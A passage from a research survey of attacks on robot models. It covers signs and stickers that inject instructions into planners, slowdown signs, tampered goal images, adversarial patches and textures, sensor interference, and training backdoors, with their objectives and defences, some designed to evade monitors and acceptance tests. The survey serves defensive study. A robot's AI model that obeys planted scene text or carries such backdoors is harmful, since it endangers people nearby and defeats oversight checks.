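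How words and pictures affect a robot depends on the system. A label may change how the robot identifies an object without changing its task, but a sign may change the task if a planner treats it as an instruction. If the prompt includes a picture or a drawn mark, an attacker may tamper with that instead.

### Labels that rename an object

Iranmanesh and Liu tested how labels affect HomeRobot, a simulated household robot that has to find an object, pick it up and put it down in a given place. In each episode, they put a sticker naming the requested object on a surface along the robot's route, closer to the robot's starting point than the real object.

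A detector called DETIC outlines the objects in the camera image and locates them in space. CLIP then compares each outlined region with the requested name. Without an attack, the requested object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, so Iranmanesh and Liu set the threshold at 0.28. A sticker can score as high as the real object, so a threshold high enough to reject the sticker would also reject the object. When a region passes the threshold, the robot adds the new label to a stored 3D map of five-centimetre cells. The planning software uses the map to send the robot to the labelled position, where the robot picks up whatever is there without checking the label again. In several episodes, the robot detected the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds and then came back for it.

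Without an attack, the robot completed only 10 of the 1,199 available episodes, and in another 49 it failed only when putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu restricted the attack to these 59 episodes, since failures in the rest could have had other causes. The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of them, or 67.8%. It delivered that object in seven episodes, and in the other 33 it carried the object to the destination but failed to put it down. In the remaining 19, the sticker never reached the threshold and had no visible effect.

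In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the "wrong object" was the sticker itself. The simulator uses distance to determine whether a grasp succeeds and doesn't model contact, so a real gripper might have struggled to lift a flat piece of paper. In the other three cases, the robot took a knife standing in front of the sticker. These cases are more worrying, but there are very few of them.

Iranmanesh and Liu also had to add CLIP to the robot, because the standard version uses only DETIC, which printed words don't fool. They defend the change by pointing to other robots that rely on CLIP, and they confirmed the weakness in one of them, a navigation system called EmbCLIP. The 67.8% figure therefore applies to a plausible design that they built for the test.

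They suggest three untested fixes: confirming a label from several viewpoints before storing it, treating regions with printed text as suspect, and running the classifier again just before the grasp. The last would probably achieve little if the classifier were still CLIP, because the sticker was in view when the robot made the grasp and would presumably have scored just as high the second time.

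### Signs that a planner reads as orders

When a language model plans the robot's actions, a sign can act as an instruction as well as rename an object. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (*CHAI*, 2025) searched for signs that take over drones and road vehicles. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, 2026) put printed notes on a table where a model planned how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Li and Chen (*Extended to Reality*, 2026) placed objects with writing on them, such as whiteboards, in rooms and streets and asked models to describe the surroundings. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (*When Prompts Control Robots*, 2026) attacked a planner that controls up to three simulated kitchen robots. All four studies call their attacks prompt injection, although a survey of robot security (*SoK*, 2026) classes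 the signs in *CHAI* as manipulation of the scene.

| Study | How the text reached the model | What counted as success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | camera images, simulated and real | the model gives the attacker's command | up to 72.8% (drone landing), 81.8% (driving) and 95.5% (tracking); at least 87% in the best tests on a real vehicle |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | photographs of a real table | the plan has the item and basket the attacker wanted | GPT-4o 27.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4%, Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0% |
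| Li and Chen | camera views | the model gives the attacker's false description | 57.5–66.5% in virtual scenes, 52.3% and 55.8% in real ones |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | typed directly into the planner's input | share of the attacker's actions carried out | 65% for the two best wordings, with one robot |

These figures measure different things, so ranking them would make little sense. No robot arm moved in the sorting study, and Li and Chen's models only had to describe a scene. Nagaraja and colleagues' planner cannot read text in images, so they added the words directly to its list of observations, as if a sign had been transcribed perfectly. They describe their rates as an upper bound because a real camera would misread or miss some of the text.

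A sign's appearance and position can matter as much as its wording. Burbano and colleagues found that a plain sign did not make a driving model proceed towards pedestrians, but the same word in different colours did. When Li and Chen had GPT-5 suggest a single position for the object, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false description in about 30% of cases. Comparing several candidate positions raised that to about 60%.

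A model can read a sign without obeying it. In the sorting study, the models' written explanations nearly always mentioned the note when an attack succeeded, but they also mentioned notes that the models did not follow. Samarakoon and colleagues ran 5,670 trials, but each model faced only 180 distinct attacks. They ran each combination of note, table layout and command ten times at a setting that makes the models nearly deterministic, so the repeats add little evidence.

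In the kitchen study, a single call to the language model chooses the actions of all the robots, with their observations listed in a fixed order. Text injected into the first robot's observations made the second robot misbehave in all five runs, but text injected into the second robot's observations never affected the first. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that the model has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reaches the injected text. That explanation is doubtful, because a language model reads its whole prompt before it writes any action. When each robot had its own call, the attack's spread between robots fell from 60% to zero, though a reworded attack later got through the robots' shared memory in one of five runs. The 60% came from repeating the condition that had earlier given 100%, so results from five runs are noisy. In 13 of the 30 attacked runs with two or three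 robots, the team completed both the owner's task and the attacker's, so a monitor that only checked the owner's task would not have detected the attack.

One defence is to tell the model to ignore any instructions in the image. In Li and Chen's test, this lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 65.1% to 43.4%. Ignoring all text would also be unsafe, since a robot should heed a sign that says the microwave is out of order. Chang and colleagues tested seven models with both helpful and misleading signs and found that none could reliably follow the helpful ones while ignoring the misleading ones. They propose separating perception from decision-making, so that the system judges a sign's reliability before acting on it. In their tests, this preserved more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%.

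Attackers can disguise orders as facts, so a robot that accepts facts from signs but refuses orders can still be manipulated. One of the two most effective wordings in the kitchen study was a false notice that certain objects were contaminated.

Most of these planners ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may respond quite differently.

### Signs that make the model think too long

The more reasoning a model writes out, the longer it takes to answer. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, looked for readable signs that make a driving model reason at length about hypothetical driving problems instead of the scene in front of it. Even if the model's decision doesn't change, the delay can be dangerous.

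The team tested its four best signs on 3,000 new road images with three models. Responses took between 1.15 and 6.96 times as long. The largest slowdown was in Gemma 3, the model used to find the signs, while the other two took at most 3.11 times as long. The team also printed a sign and placed it in front of a robot vehicle's camera in an office. One model then took 4.74 times as long to respond, and the others took about twice as long. Random text had almost no effect. In one example, the model took 8.2 seconds with random text in the image and 47.7 seconds with an optimised sign.

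Han and colleagues recommend limiting the model's time and output length, with a safe fallback when it reaches either limit. This caps the delay, but it presumably also lets an attacker trigger the fallback at will, so a sign could still stop the robot if the fallback is to stop.

### Would the same signs work on an end-to-end policy?

None of these experiments attacked an end-to-end manipulation policy. Iranmanesh and Liu expect VLAs to be vulnerable to misleading labels too, because OpenVLA's SigLIP image encoder also misclassifies objects that carry them. A printed word therefore probably affects the policy's internal vectors, but it may not change what the arm does. Most VLAs also lack a stored map of labels, so a sticker would have to mislead the policy again with each new image.

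Written commands in the scene seem less likely to work on current VLAs than on planners, though this is conjecture. Training on robot demonstrations does little to teach a policy to act on writing in the scene, and a policy like OpenVLA-OFT, which largely ignores its instruction, would be unlikely to follow a sign. π0.5 makes more use of its instruction, but it receives a printed word as image patches, not as the text tokens that the misspelling attacks exploited. Labels may matter more when a task requires telling similar objects apart.

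The slowdown attack should have little effect on a VLA that does a fixed amount of computation per action, such as OpenVLA, which generates seven tokens for each one. A policy that writes out its reasoning before it moves could be more exposed. If a planner gives a VLA its instructions, a sign that fools the planner can misdirect the VLA too.

### Tampered goal images and drawn marks

A picture in the prompt is a different matter, because the robot is supposed to follow it. The clearest direct test is by Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*. They attacked LeWorldModel, a system that plans from a camera image and a goal image showing the desired result. An encoder turns each image into a vector of 192 numbers. A second network predicts the vector ẑ that a sequence of actions would lead to, and a planner searches for the sequence with the lowest cost

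C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

where z_g is the vector of the goal image. If an attacker shifts z_g, the planner competently pursues the wrong goal.

The attack alters the goal image so that its vector resembles that of a scene with the object somewhere else. Each colour value changes by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can't see. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, this lowered success from 87.0% to 32.3% over 300 episodes. Replacing the image with one of the wrong goal lowered success to 18.3%, so the invisible change had most of the effect of a full swap. Random noise twice as large did not reduce success.

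Success also fell from 86.0% to 38.4% in a navigation task and from 61.2% to 29.6% in a task with a simple two-dimensional arm. In a cube-moving task it fell only from 70.0% to 53.6%, largely because the cube was already close enough to the true goal at the start of 73% of episodes.

LeWorldModel has a built-in monitor that compares each new camera image with what the model predicted. The model never predicts the goal image, so the monitor doesn't check it. A defence that monitors only the camera feed wouldn't check the goal image either. The attacker needed the encoder's weights and digital access to the goal image, but had to edit it only once, before the task began.

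LeWorldModel is a planner with a learned world model, not a VLA. Comparable tests on policies whose prompts mix text and images are hard to find. *Rethinking the Intermediate Features in Adversarial Attacks* (2024) targets VIMA, which takes such prompts, but the attack adds a text prefix and doesn't change the images.

These policies are designed to act on the pictures in the prompt, so if an attacker replaces the picture of the red block with one of a blue mug, a policy that works perfectly will move the mug. In the "Place [image1] into [image2]" format of Fan and colleagues, the words don't identify the objects, so the policy can't check the pictures against them. An invisible change to a picture might also redirect VIMA or Interleave-VLA, but this is conjecture. LeWorldModel steers towards a single goal vector, whereas these policies learned from demonstrations how to combine the prompt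 with the scene. That difference could make them more or less sensitive to such a change.

The literature seems to contain no direct attacks on sketches, arrows or highlighted regions, although robots already use such marks. *Action-Sketcher* (2026) guides a manipulation policy with boxes and arrows. *AnyUser* (2026) turns drawings on photographs into robot commands, and describes how a user could also draw regions for the robot to avoid. An attacker able to edit such a drawing could erase a forbidden region, and the planner would then have no instruction to avoid it. More speculatively, an arrow taped to the table might pass for a user's mark. This seems possible if the system draws its marks onto the camera image before passing it to the model, and less likely if it sends them separately as coordinates.

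## How do patches, textured objects and sensor interference mislead the robot?

Unlike a sign, an adversarial patch needs no words to mislead a robot. An attacker computes the patch's colours so that a policy acts wrongly whenever the patch is in view. In simulation, patches covering about 5% of the camera image have made OpenVLA fail every task in LIBERO. Tests on real robots are much rarer and show weaker effects. Most of these patch attacks required access to the weights of at least one model.

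### Choosing one pattern for many scenes

A patch has to keep working while the arm moves and the user asks for different things. The attacker therefore scores each candidate pattern on many recorded scenes at once. Let f be the policy, x a camera image, ℓ the instruction and δ the pattern. T is a random change to the pattern's position, angle or brightness, and x ⊕ T(δ) is the image with the changed pattern in it. The attacker looks for

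δ* = arg max E[ D( f(x ⊕ T(δ), ℓ), f(x, ℓ) ) ]

D is the distance between the robot's actions with and without the pattern, and E is the average over scenes, instructions and random changes. This averaging allows one pattern to work in many scenes. A pattern fitted to a single image might do more harm on that image, but would probably stop working as soon as the arm moved.

A white-box attacker can use gradients to improve the pattern step by step. A black-box attacker has to run the policy with slightly different patterns and compare the results, which is much slower. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the distance between the policy's action and a chosen action, rather than measuring distance from the clean action. The attacker can also compare vectors inside the network instead of final actions. Models encode actions in different ways, so a pattern aimed at these earlier vectors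 is more likely to work on several models.

Most of the patches described here existed only digitally. Researchers pasted them into a simulator's camera images, so the patches did not tilt, shrink or fall into shadow as printed ones would.

### Patches that change the action

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, built three attacks on OpenVLA, all with full access to its weights. UADA (Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack) pushes the chosen action dimensions towards whichever end of their range is further from the correct value, because moving the output into a neighbouring bin counts as an error but hardly changes what the arm does. UPA (Untargeted Position-aware Attack) turns the gripper's direction of travel away from the correct one. TMA (Targeted Manipulation Attack) makes the model output a value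 the attacker picks. In the main tests this value was zero, which stops movement along the chosen axis.

The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites, including tasks that OpenVLA fails without a patch.

| Patch | Made from simulated images | Made from recordings of real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| UADA, on all three position dimensions | 100% | 100% |
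| UPA | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| TMA, on all three position dimensions | 100% | 86.6% |

All of these tests took place in simulation. Wang, Han and colleagues call the second setup "physical", but only the images used to make the patch came from real robots. With the patch digitally pasted into those images, UADA moved the attacked dimension by 32.6% of the largest possible distance.

Random noise adds only about five points to the failure rate, so the computed pattern causes nearly all the damage. The new objectives matter less than the table suggests, because an older attack, which only tries to make a classifier choose any wrong answer, caused at least 99.5% failure with patches made from simulated images. UADA did better than the older attack when the patches were made from real recordings. When attacking a single dimension on the Object suite, it caused 98.8% failure, compared with 60.8% for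 the older attack.

TMA is a targeted attack, but its 100% failure rate counts every failed task, whether or not the robot did what the attacker intended. With patches made from simulated images, holding one position dimension at zero caused at least 99% of tasks to fail. Holding one of the rotations at zero caused only 67.6% to fail, presumably because many tasks don't need that rotation.

A physical test put a UADA patch in front of a UR10e arm with one fixed camera. Over 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulation, the attack succeeded slightly more than 43% of the time, and the arm moved erratically. This is less than half the rate in simulation, and without a failure rate for the same arm with no patch, it is hard to say how many of the failures the patch caused.

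### Patches that disturb the image features

UADA depends on knowing how OpenVLA turns tokens into movements. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) present EDPA (Embedding Disruption Patch Attack), which requires only the encoders that turn the camera image and the instruction into vectors. It looks for a pattern that moves the image vectors away from their clean values and changes how well they match the vectors for the instruction's words.

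An EDPA patch changes OpenVLA's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on each part of the image. Normally the words draw on the arm and the relevant objects, and a random patch leaves this largely unchanged. With an EDPA patch, they draw mostly on the patch itself, starting in the first layer.

| Policy | Failure without a patch | With a random patch | With an EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
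| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

These are again averages over the LIBERO suites, with patches pasted into simulated images. A random patch harmed OpenVLA much more here than in the earlier study by Wang, Han and colleagues, perhaps because they had chosen positions that didn't cover the robot or any objects. About 21 of the 75 points that EDPA added may therefore have little to do with the computed pattern.

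OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch. A real attacker could not easily do this, because one printed patch would appear in both views at different angles. Even with this advantage, the attack was weaker than on OpenVLA. The second view may make the models harder to attack, but they also differ from OpenVLA in many other ways.

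"Model-agnostic" describes the method, since the team made a separate patch for each policy, using that policy's encoder. The results do not show that one patch works on all three policies. An attacker who lacks the encoder could try making the patch with the public VLM the policy was built from.

### Patches that imitate the arm

Both teams noticed that their patches came to look like parts of a robot arm, although the objectives did not require this. Xu and colleagues suspect that the image encoder has overfitted to the arm, which appears in nearly every training image taken from a fixed camera.

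Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Hijack* that a policy must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so a patch that passes for the arm gives it the wrong starting point. Their attack uses a patch that weakens the features the encoder normally computes for the most salient regions, including the real arm, and whose own features resemble those of a robot arm. The attacker needs one model's weights to make the patch, then uses it on other models.

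Researchers made a patch using the OpenVLA variant trained for the Spatial suite, where it caused a 100% failure rate, and then tested it on 11 other models. Three were OpenVLA variants, and the rest were four variants each of UniVLA and CronusVLA, two VLAs that encode actions differently. The following averages come from simulation and include tasks that fail even without a patch.

| Patch | Other OpenVLA variants | UniVLA | CronusVLA | All 11 models |
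|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 5.1% | 8.3% | 12.7% |
| Random noise | 33.5% | 6.9% | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| Picture of a robot arm | 44.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| UADA, on three dimensions | 96.2% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 37.5% |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.9% | 73.6% | 21.1% | 61.6% |

The patch transfers very well to UniVLA on three of the four suites, but it caused a failure rate of only 25.2% on the fourth, Goal. It is weak against CronusVLA. That model uses several successive frames instead of one, which may help it resist the patch, though this is conjecture. The team did not test the patch on π0.

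The evidence that policies mistake the patch for their own arm is mixed. A plain picture of an arm raised the failure rate of the Spatial variant of OpenVLA from 16.0% to 66.2%, while noise raised it to 26.8%. On UniVLA and CronusVLA, however, the picture did little more than noise. When Fu and colleagues removed the part of the objective that weakens the original features, the attack lost nearly all its effect, while removing either source of arm-like features weakened it less. Much of the attack's strength may therefore come from disturbing the image features, as EDPA does, and some from imitating the arm.

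Fu and colleagues also made UADA patches from recordings of real robots and tested them on the four OpenVLA variants in simulation. With three dimensions under attack, the failure rates were between 28.4% and 49.4%, barely higher than with noise. But Wang, Han and colleagues had reported 100% on every suite in what seems to be the same setting. Differences in the patch's position or in the effort spent optimising it could explain some of the gap. While the gap remains unexplained, VLA-Hijack's large lead over UADA in this setting (63.7% to 18.7% on average over 12 models) is doubtful. Its lead in the table above is more credible, because there UADA worked about as well on OpenVLA as its inventors reported.

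Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, also tried to make patches that transfer. Their attack, UPA-RFAS, is unrelated to UPA despite the name. It changes the image features of one accessible model, increases the attention weights between the instruction's words and the patch, and disrupts the match between image and text. The patch is optimised on images with faint changes that counteract it, so that it depends less on the details of one model. The team reports transfer between models, tasks and viewpoints, including in tests on a physical robot.

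### Faint changes that stop the arm

An attacker may prefer a robot that does nothing. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for images that make a model output the token for "stop" or "do nothing" whatever the user asks. Their attack changes every pixel of the camera image rather than adding a patch, shifting each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker therefore needs digital access to the image feed, as well as the model's weights.

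Since the attacker does not know what the user will ask, the image has to work for many instructions. FreezeVLA repeatedly replaces words in a set of instructions with synonyms that make the model less likely to stop, then adjusts the image until the model stops even with the new wording. The table gives the share of images that froze each model. SpatialVLA is a policy with added information about 3D positions.

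| Change to the image | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Computed for one instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| Computed for varied instructions | 70.1% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| FreezeVLA | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

Most of the gain comes from using varied instructions, and searching for resistant synonyms adds 2 to 11 points. The attack transfers between instructions, but the study did not test whether an image made for one model freezes another.

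The 59.8% result for π0 may be weak evidence about the flow-matching model. Wang, Li and colleagues describe π0 as ending its actions with a stop token, but the flow-matching π0 does not output actions as tokens. They presumably attacked its token-based variant, π0-FAST.

The experiments used images from LIBERO rather than a physical robot. They measured only whether an image froze the model, not whether a task failed over a full run. The team argues that freezing sustains itself, because an arm that doesn't move keeps the same view, so the altered image still works. This seems plausible if nothing else in the scene moves, but a person walking past would change the view, and the attacker might then have to compute a new image.

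Stopping is often the safest way for a robot to fail, but a stationary arm can look as if it has finished or is waiting. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that this could delay human intervention, which matters if the task is urgent.

### Textures on the object itself

How well a flat patch works depends on the viewing angle. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the surface colours of the object the robot has to handle. The policy can hardly avoid using images of this object, and the pattern turns with the object.

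LIBERO's simulator can display a textured object, but it can't calculate how changing the texture would alter the policy's action. The team therefore drew the object again with a renderer that allows this calculation, and inserted it into the simulator's image with matching position and lighting. They also gave more weight to moments when the scene changes quickly, such as the grasp, because a mistake there is hard to undo.

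| Policy | Clean object | Random-noise texture | Tex3D, untargeted | Tex3D, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

These are failure rates in simulation, averaged over the LIBERO suites, and the attacker had each model's weights. The highest single result was 96.7%, for the targeted attack on OpenVLA in the Spatial suite. OpenVLA failed 15.6% of those tasks with the clean object and between 18.8% and 24.4% when the object was painted one plain colour, so an unfamiliar appearance alone explains little of the effect.

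In the targeted version, the attacker tries to send the gripper towards a different target. The model's actions stayed close to the prescribed actions, but the table, like TMA's, reports only failures of the original task.

Textures transfer best between related models. Those made on OpenVLA caused failure rates of 61.5% to 70.6% on OpenVLA-OFT, depending on the suite, but only 27.8% to 36.5% on π0.5. Textures made on π0 caused failure rates of 49.2% to 58.4% on π0.5. Even the lowest of these rates is far above π0.5's failure rate without the textures, so keeping the weights secret reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

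In simulation, changing the camera angle lowered the failure rate under a flat patch from 100% to 67.4%, while the rate with Tex3D's textured objects stayed above 80%. Physical tests used 3D-printed objects and a Franka Panda arm with one camera, with 100 trials per task. The arm failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials with Tex3D objects, 40.8% to 50.8% with flat patches, and 49.8% to 56.6% with flat patches optimised for varied viewing conditions. The attacks can be ranked from these results, but estimating the share of failures caused by the texture also requires the same arm's failure rate with a clean object.

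### A ball on the table

An attacker cannot always change the colours of the robot's target. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a separate patterned ball, six centimetres across, which only has to be in view. The attacker does not need access to the policy's weights. They repeatedly run the policy in simulation with two slightly different patterns and adjust the design towards the more harmful one. This process took about a week on one data-centre GPU.

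The tests ran π0 and RDT on 13 tasks in the RoboTwin simulator. Both policies produce actions by refining noise, and RDT is designed for two-armed robots. The easy version of the tasks has a clean table, and the hard version adds unrelated objects and varies the lighting and materials. The averages below are recalculated from the single-task results because the printed averages do not quite match them.

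| Policy and setting | Success without the ball | Success with the ball | Loss in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 54% |
| RDT, hard | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 94% |
| π0, easy | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 52% |
| π0, hard | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 95% |

The reported drops of 31.2% to 39.9% are therefore in percentage points. They look similar in the easy and hard settings, but the robot had few successes to lose in the hard setting.

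Yang and colleagues did not test a plain ball, so some of the loss may come from having any extra object on the table. In another experiment, they optimised the pattern only to make the arm shake, and a ball of the same size lowered success by 7.7 to 11.6 points. A plain ball would presumably do no more harm than that, so the full pattern would account for most of the loss.

The ball did not have to be placed exactly. Success still fell by 14.3 to 18.6 points when only one camera could see the ball. Views from the wrist cameras mattered more than the view from above, probably because the wrist cameras guide the grasp.

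The team also printed the ball and put it in front of a real two-armed Aloha robot for five of the tasks. Average success fell by 25.6 points with RDT, from 43.2% to 17.6%, and by 31.8 points with π0, from 60.2% to 28.4%. The team describes these as falls of 81.4% and 82.2%, but those figures are the share of the simulated effect that remained on the real robot. The test includes a clean baseline, which makes the physical result interpretable, but the team doesn't give the number of trials.

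The ball is "universal" only in a limited sense. The team optimised the ball's pattern on the same two models they attacked, and apparently on the same tasks, so its effect on other policies is unknown.

### Interference with cameras and microphones

An attacker can also disturb the robot's sensors without adding anything to the scene. Strong light can dazzle a camera, electromagnetic interference can corrupt its signal, and ultrasound can make a microphone register speech that nobody in the room heard. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six attacks on cameras and two on microphones. They modelled how each attack changes the sensor's output, used these models to test a range of VLAs in simulation, and then checked the attacks on real robots. The damage depended on the task and the policy's design.

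This kind of interference requires suitable equipment near the robot, but no knowledge of the model. Steering an arm to a chosen place this way is presumably hard, but making the robot fail may be easy, since policies succeeded much less often when Fei and colleagues only moved the camera.

Attacks on microphones matter when the robot takes spoken instructions. A false spoken command changes the prompt, and a policy that obeys it is working as designed, so the system has to verify who spoke. Drowning out the user's voice may not stop the robot, because a policy that relies heavily on visual shortcuts, such as OpenVLA-OFT, may act even if the system passes it an empty instruction.

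### Retraining against patches and interference

Simple image filters don't seem to help much. JPEG compression, added noise, blurring and coarser colours left OpenVLA's failure rate under the Tex3D attack at about 87%. Finding and removing the suspicious part of the image is a more promising way to protect a finished policy, at least against patches. The alternative is to retrain some or all of the policy.

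Xu and colleagues retrained only OpenVLA's image encoder. They trained it to give a patched image the same vectors that the old encoder gave the clean image, and to leave the vectors of clean images unchanged so that the rest of the policy could use them without retraining. They kept generating new patches during training and regularly restarted from a random one, because an encoder trained on only one patch might learn to ignore only that one.

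| Patch | Failure with the original encoder | Failure with the retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |

The retrained encoder almost eliminates the harm from random patches and barely lowers performance on clean images. It also helps against two attacks not used in the retraining. Still, OpenVLA fails most of its tasks under every computed patch. The benefit is largest on the Spatial suite, where the failure rate under EDPA fell to 39.4%, and smallest on Long, where it fell only to 91.2%. Long tasks give a patch more time to cause a decisive mistake. If the attacker computed these patches for the old encoder, patches made for the new one could do more damage.

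Lu, Chen and colleagues similarly propose training the policy on disturbed inputs as well as clean ones to counter sensor interference. They report better robustness with little loss of normal performance. This requires training data and computing power, and somebody has to choose the disturbances in advance.

Retraining the encoder takes less compute of the two because it doesn't change the language backbone. A third party could retrain the encoder and distribute it as a weight update, at least for policies whose fine-tuning left the original encoder unchanged.

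## Can a policy be compromised before it is deployed?

An attacker who can influence a policy's training can teach it to react to an ordinary mark or object, and so doesn't have to search for a pattern that disturbs it. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that altering 0.31% of the 432 training demonstrations, which is one or two of them, was enough to make a simulated robot open its gripper whenever a red mark appeared in the camera image. Without the mark, the policy kept at least 98.5% of its normal success rate.

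### How training plants a backdoor

A backdoor uses ordinary imitation training with a second set of examples. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, write the combined objective as

loss = E_clean[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] + λ E_poisoned[ ℓ(f(x′), y*) ]

where f is the policy, x an ordinary input and y the correct action. The input x′ contains the trigger, y* is the action the attacker wants, ℓ measures the prediction error, and λ sets the weight of the poisoned examples. The two terms hardly compete as long as the policy can tell x′ from x, so a large network can learn both behaviours. An ordinary acceptance test measures only the first. The robot performs its tasks without the trigger and passes.

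How much an attacker can do depends on their access. Someone who contributes recordings to a shared dataset can only add or alter demonstrations. A company that trains the model for others can also change the loss and choose which layers to train. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes adding a backdoor to a finished model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, by flipping individual bits in its weights. With a red mug in view, the original model had a 95% success rate on LIBERO's Spatial suite, and the altered model had a 7.5% success rate.

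These are all deliberate changes, unlike the weaknesses that a policy may inherit from an honestly trained VLM.

### Objects, marks, words and starting positions

Triggers differ in what the attacker has to do once the robot is running, and in whether cleaning the camera image could remove them.

| Trigger | What the attacker must do at run time | Could cleaning the image remove it? |
|---|---|---|
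| Physical object | put it in view | yes, if the defence finds it |
| Mark in the image | attach it to the scene or alter the feed | yes, if the defence finds it |
| Words in the instruction | alter the instruction | no |
| Robot's starting position | set the arm's joints | no |

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents GoBA, an attack that adds physical objects to the training data as triggers. GoBA needs no access to the model, and it gives the robot a different goal instead of just making it fail. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a run-time detector for backdoors, illustrates the difference with a LIBERO task in which the robot should put soup and tomato sauce into a basket. Under GoBA, the robot picks up and carries a "toxic box" instead. Under two other attacks, it either moves away from the objects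 (BadVLA) or approaches one of them but opens its gripper too soon (DropVLA).

The attacker in *BadVLA* (2025) controls the training, which has two stages. The first trains the perception part of the model so that images with a trigger produce very different internal vectors from the same images without it. This lowered the cosine similarity between the two from 0.98 to 0.21. The second stage freezes the perception part and trains the rest only on data without the trigger. The later layers never learn to handle the trigger's vectors, so they produce useless actions when it appears. With a small block of pixels as the trigger, OpenVLA's success rate fell to 0% on all four LIBERO suites, but it stayed at 95% or more when the trigger was absent. Using a red mug as the trigger was almost as effective.

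In the same study, simpler data poisoning also destroyed the model's clean performance. That baseline paired the trigger with random actions, so its failure is weak evidence about better-designed poisoning. Xu, Li and colleagues, whose study first appeared as TabVLA, paired their mark with one simple action, opening the gripper, and needed very few examples. They count an attack as successful if the gripper opens within a twentieth of a second of the mark's appearance, at moments when dropping the object would matter. The backdoor tolerated moderate changes to the mark's appearance, but was much less reliable when the mark moved to a position that the poisoned demonstrations had not covered. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, report targeted success above 80% with 5% of the data poisoned. A higher poisoning rate may reflect a harder target, so comparing these rates across studies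 isn't very informative.

Text triggers are weaker than visual ones, at least when the attacker can poison only a little data. Xu, Li and colleagues found that text triggers gave unstable results, and one text-only backdoor worked in 0.72% of cases on a different task suite. This fits the evidence that many policies rely more on the scene than on the instruction. But *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that text triggers can control how a robot fails, for example by making it grasp a set distance away from the object. The method explicitly trains the policy on the difference between its normal and triggered actions, which may be why it succeeds.

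In *State Backdoor* (2026), a slight change in the robot arm's initial joint angles activates the backdoor, so a person or a camera monitor would notice nothing unusual in the scene. The attacker still needs a way to set the arm's starting position.

### Small errors inside an action chunk

A backdoor can also exploit the delay in correction that action chunks cause. Many policies output each movement as a change from the current position, so errors within a chunk add up. If a backdoor adds an error δᵢ at each step, the gripper's total error after K steps is

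E = δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_(K−1)

In *SilentDrift*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) train policies to drift slightly as the gripper approaches an object if the image contains a small red mark. A drift of one millimetre per step adds up to five centimetres over 50 steps. Chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once, explains why such small errors do so much damage. Moving from single actions to chunks of four raised the attack's success substantially, and longer chunks raised it further until the gain levelled off.

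The mark normally appears only during the approach, but leaving it in view for the whole task worked about as well. Showing it only in the last five centimetres was much less effective, because too little movement remained for the errors to accumulate.

The drift begins and ends smoothly to avoid sudden jumps that a motion check might flag. An abrupt offset did about as much damage, so the smooth start only helps hide the attack. Xu, Shang and colleagues also consider the drift invisible to human reviewers, but their evidence is example video frames, which is weaker than a test of how many altered recordings reviewers catch.

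### Planting the behaviour in flow matching

An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, attack π0's flow-matching process itself. Let x be the partly formed action chunk, o the observation and τ a clock that runs from 0 to 1. The policy starts with random noise ε and follows

dx/dτ = v(x, o, τ)

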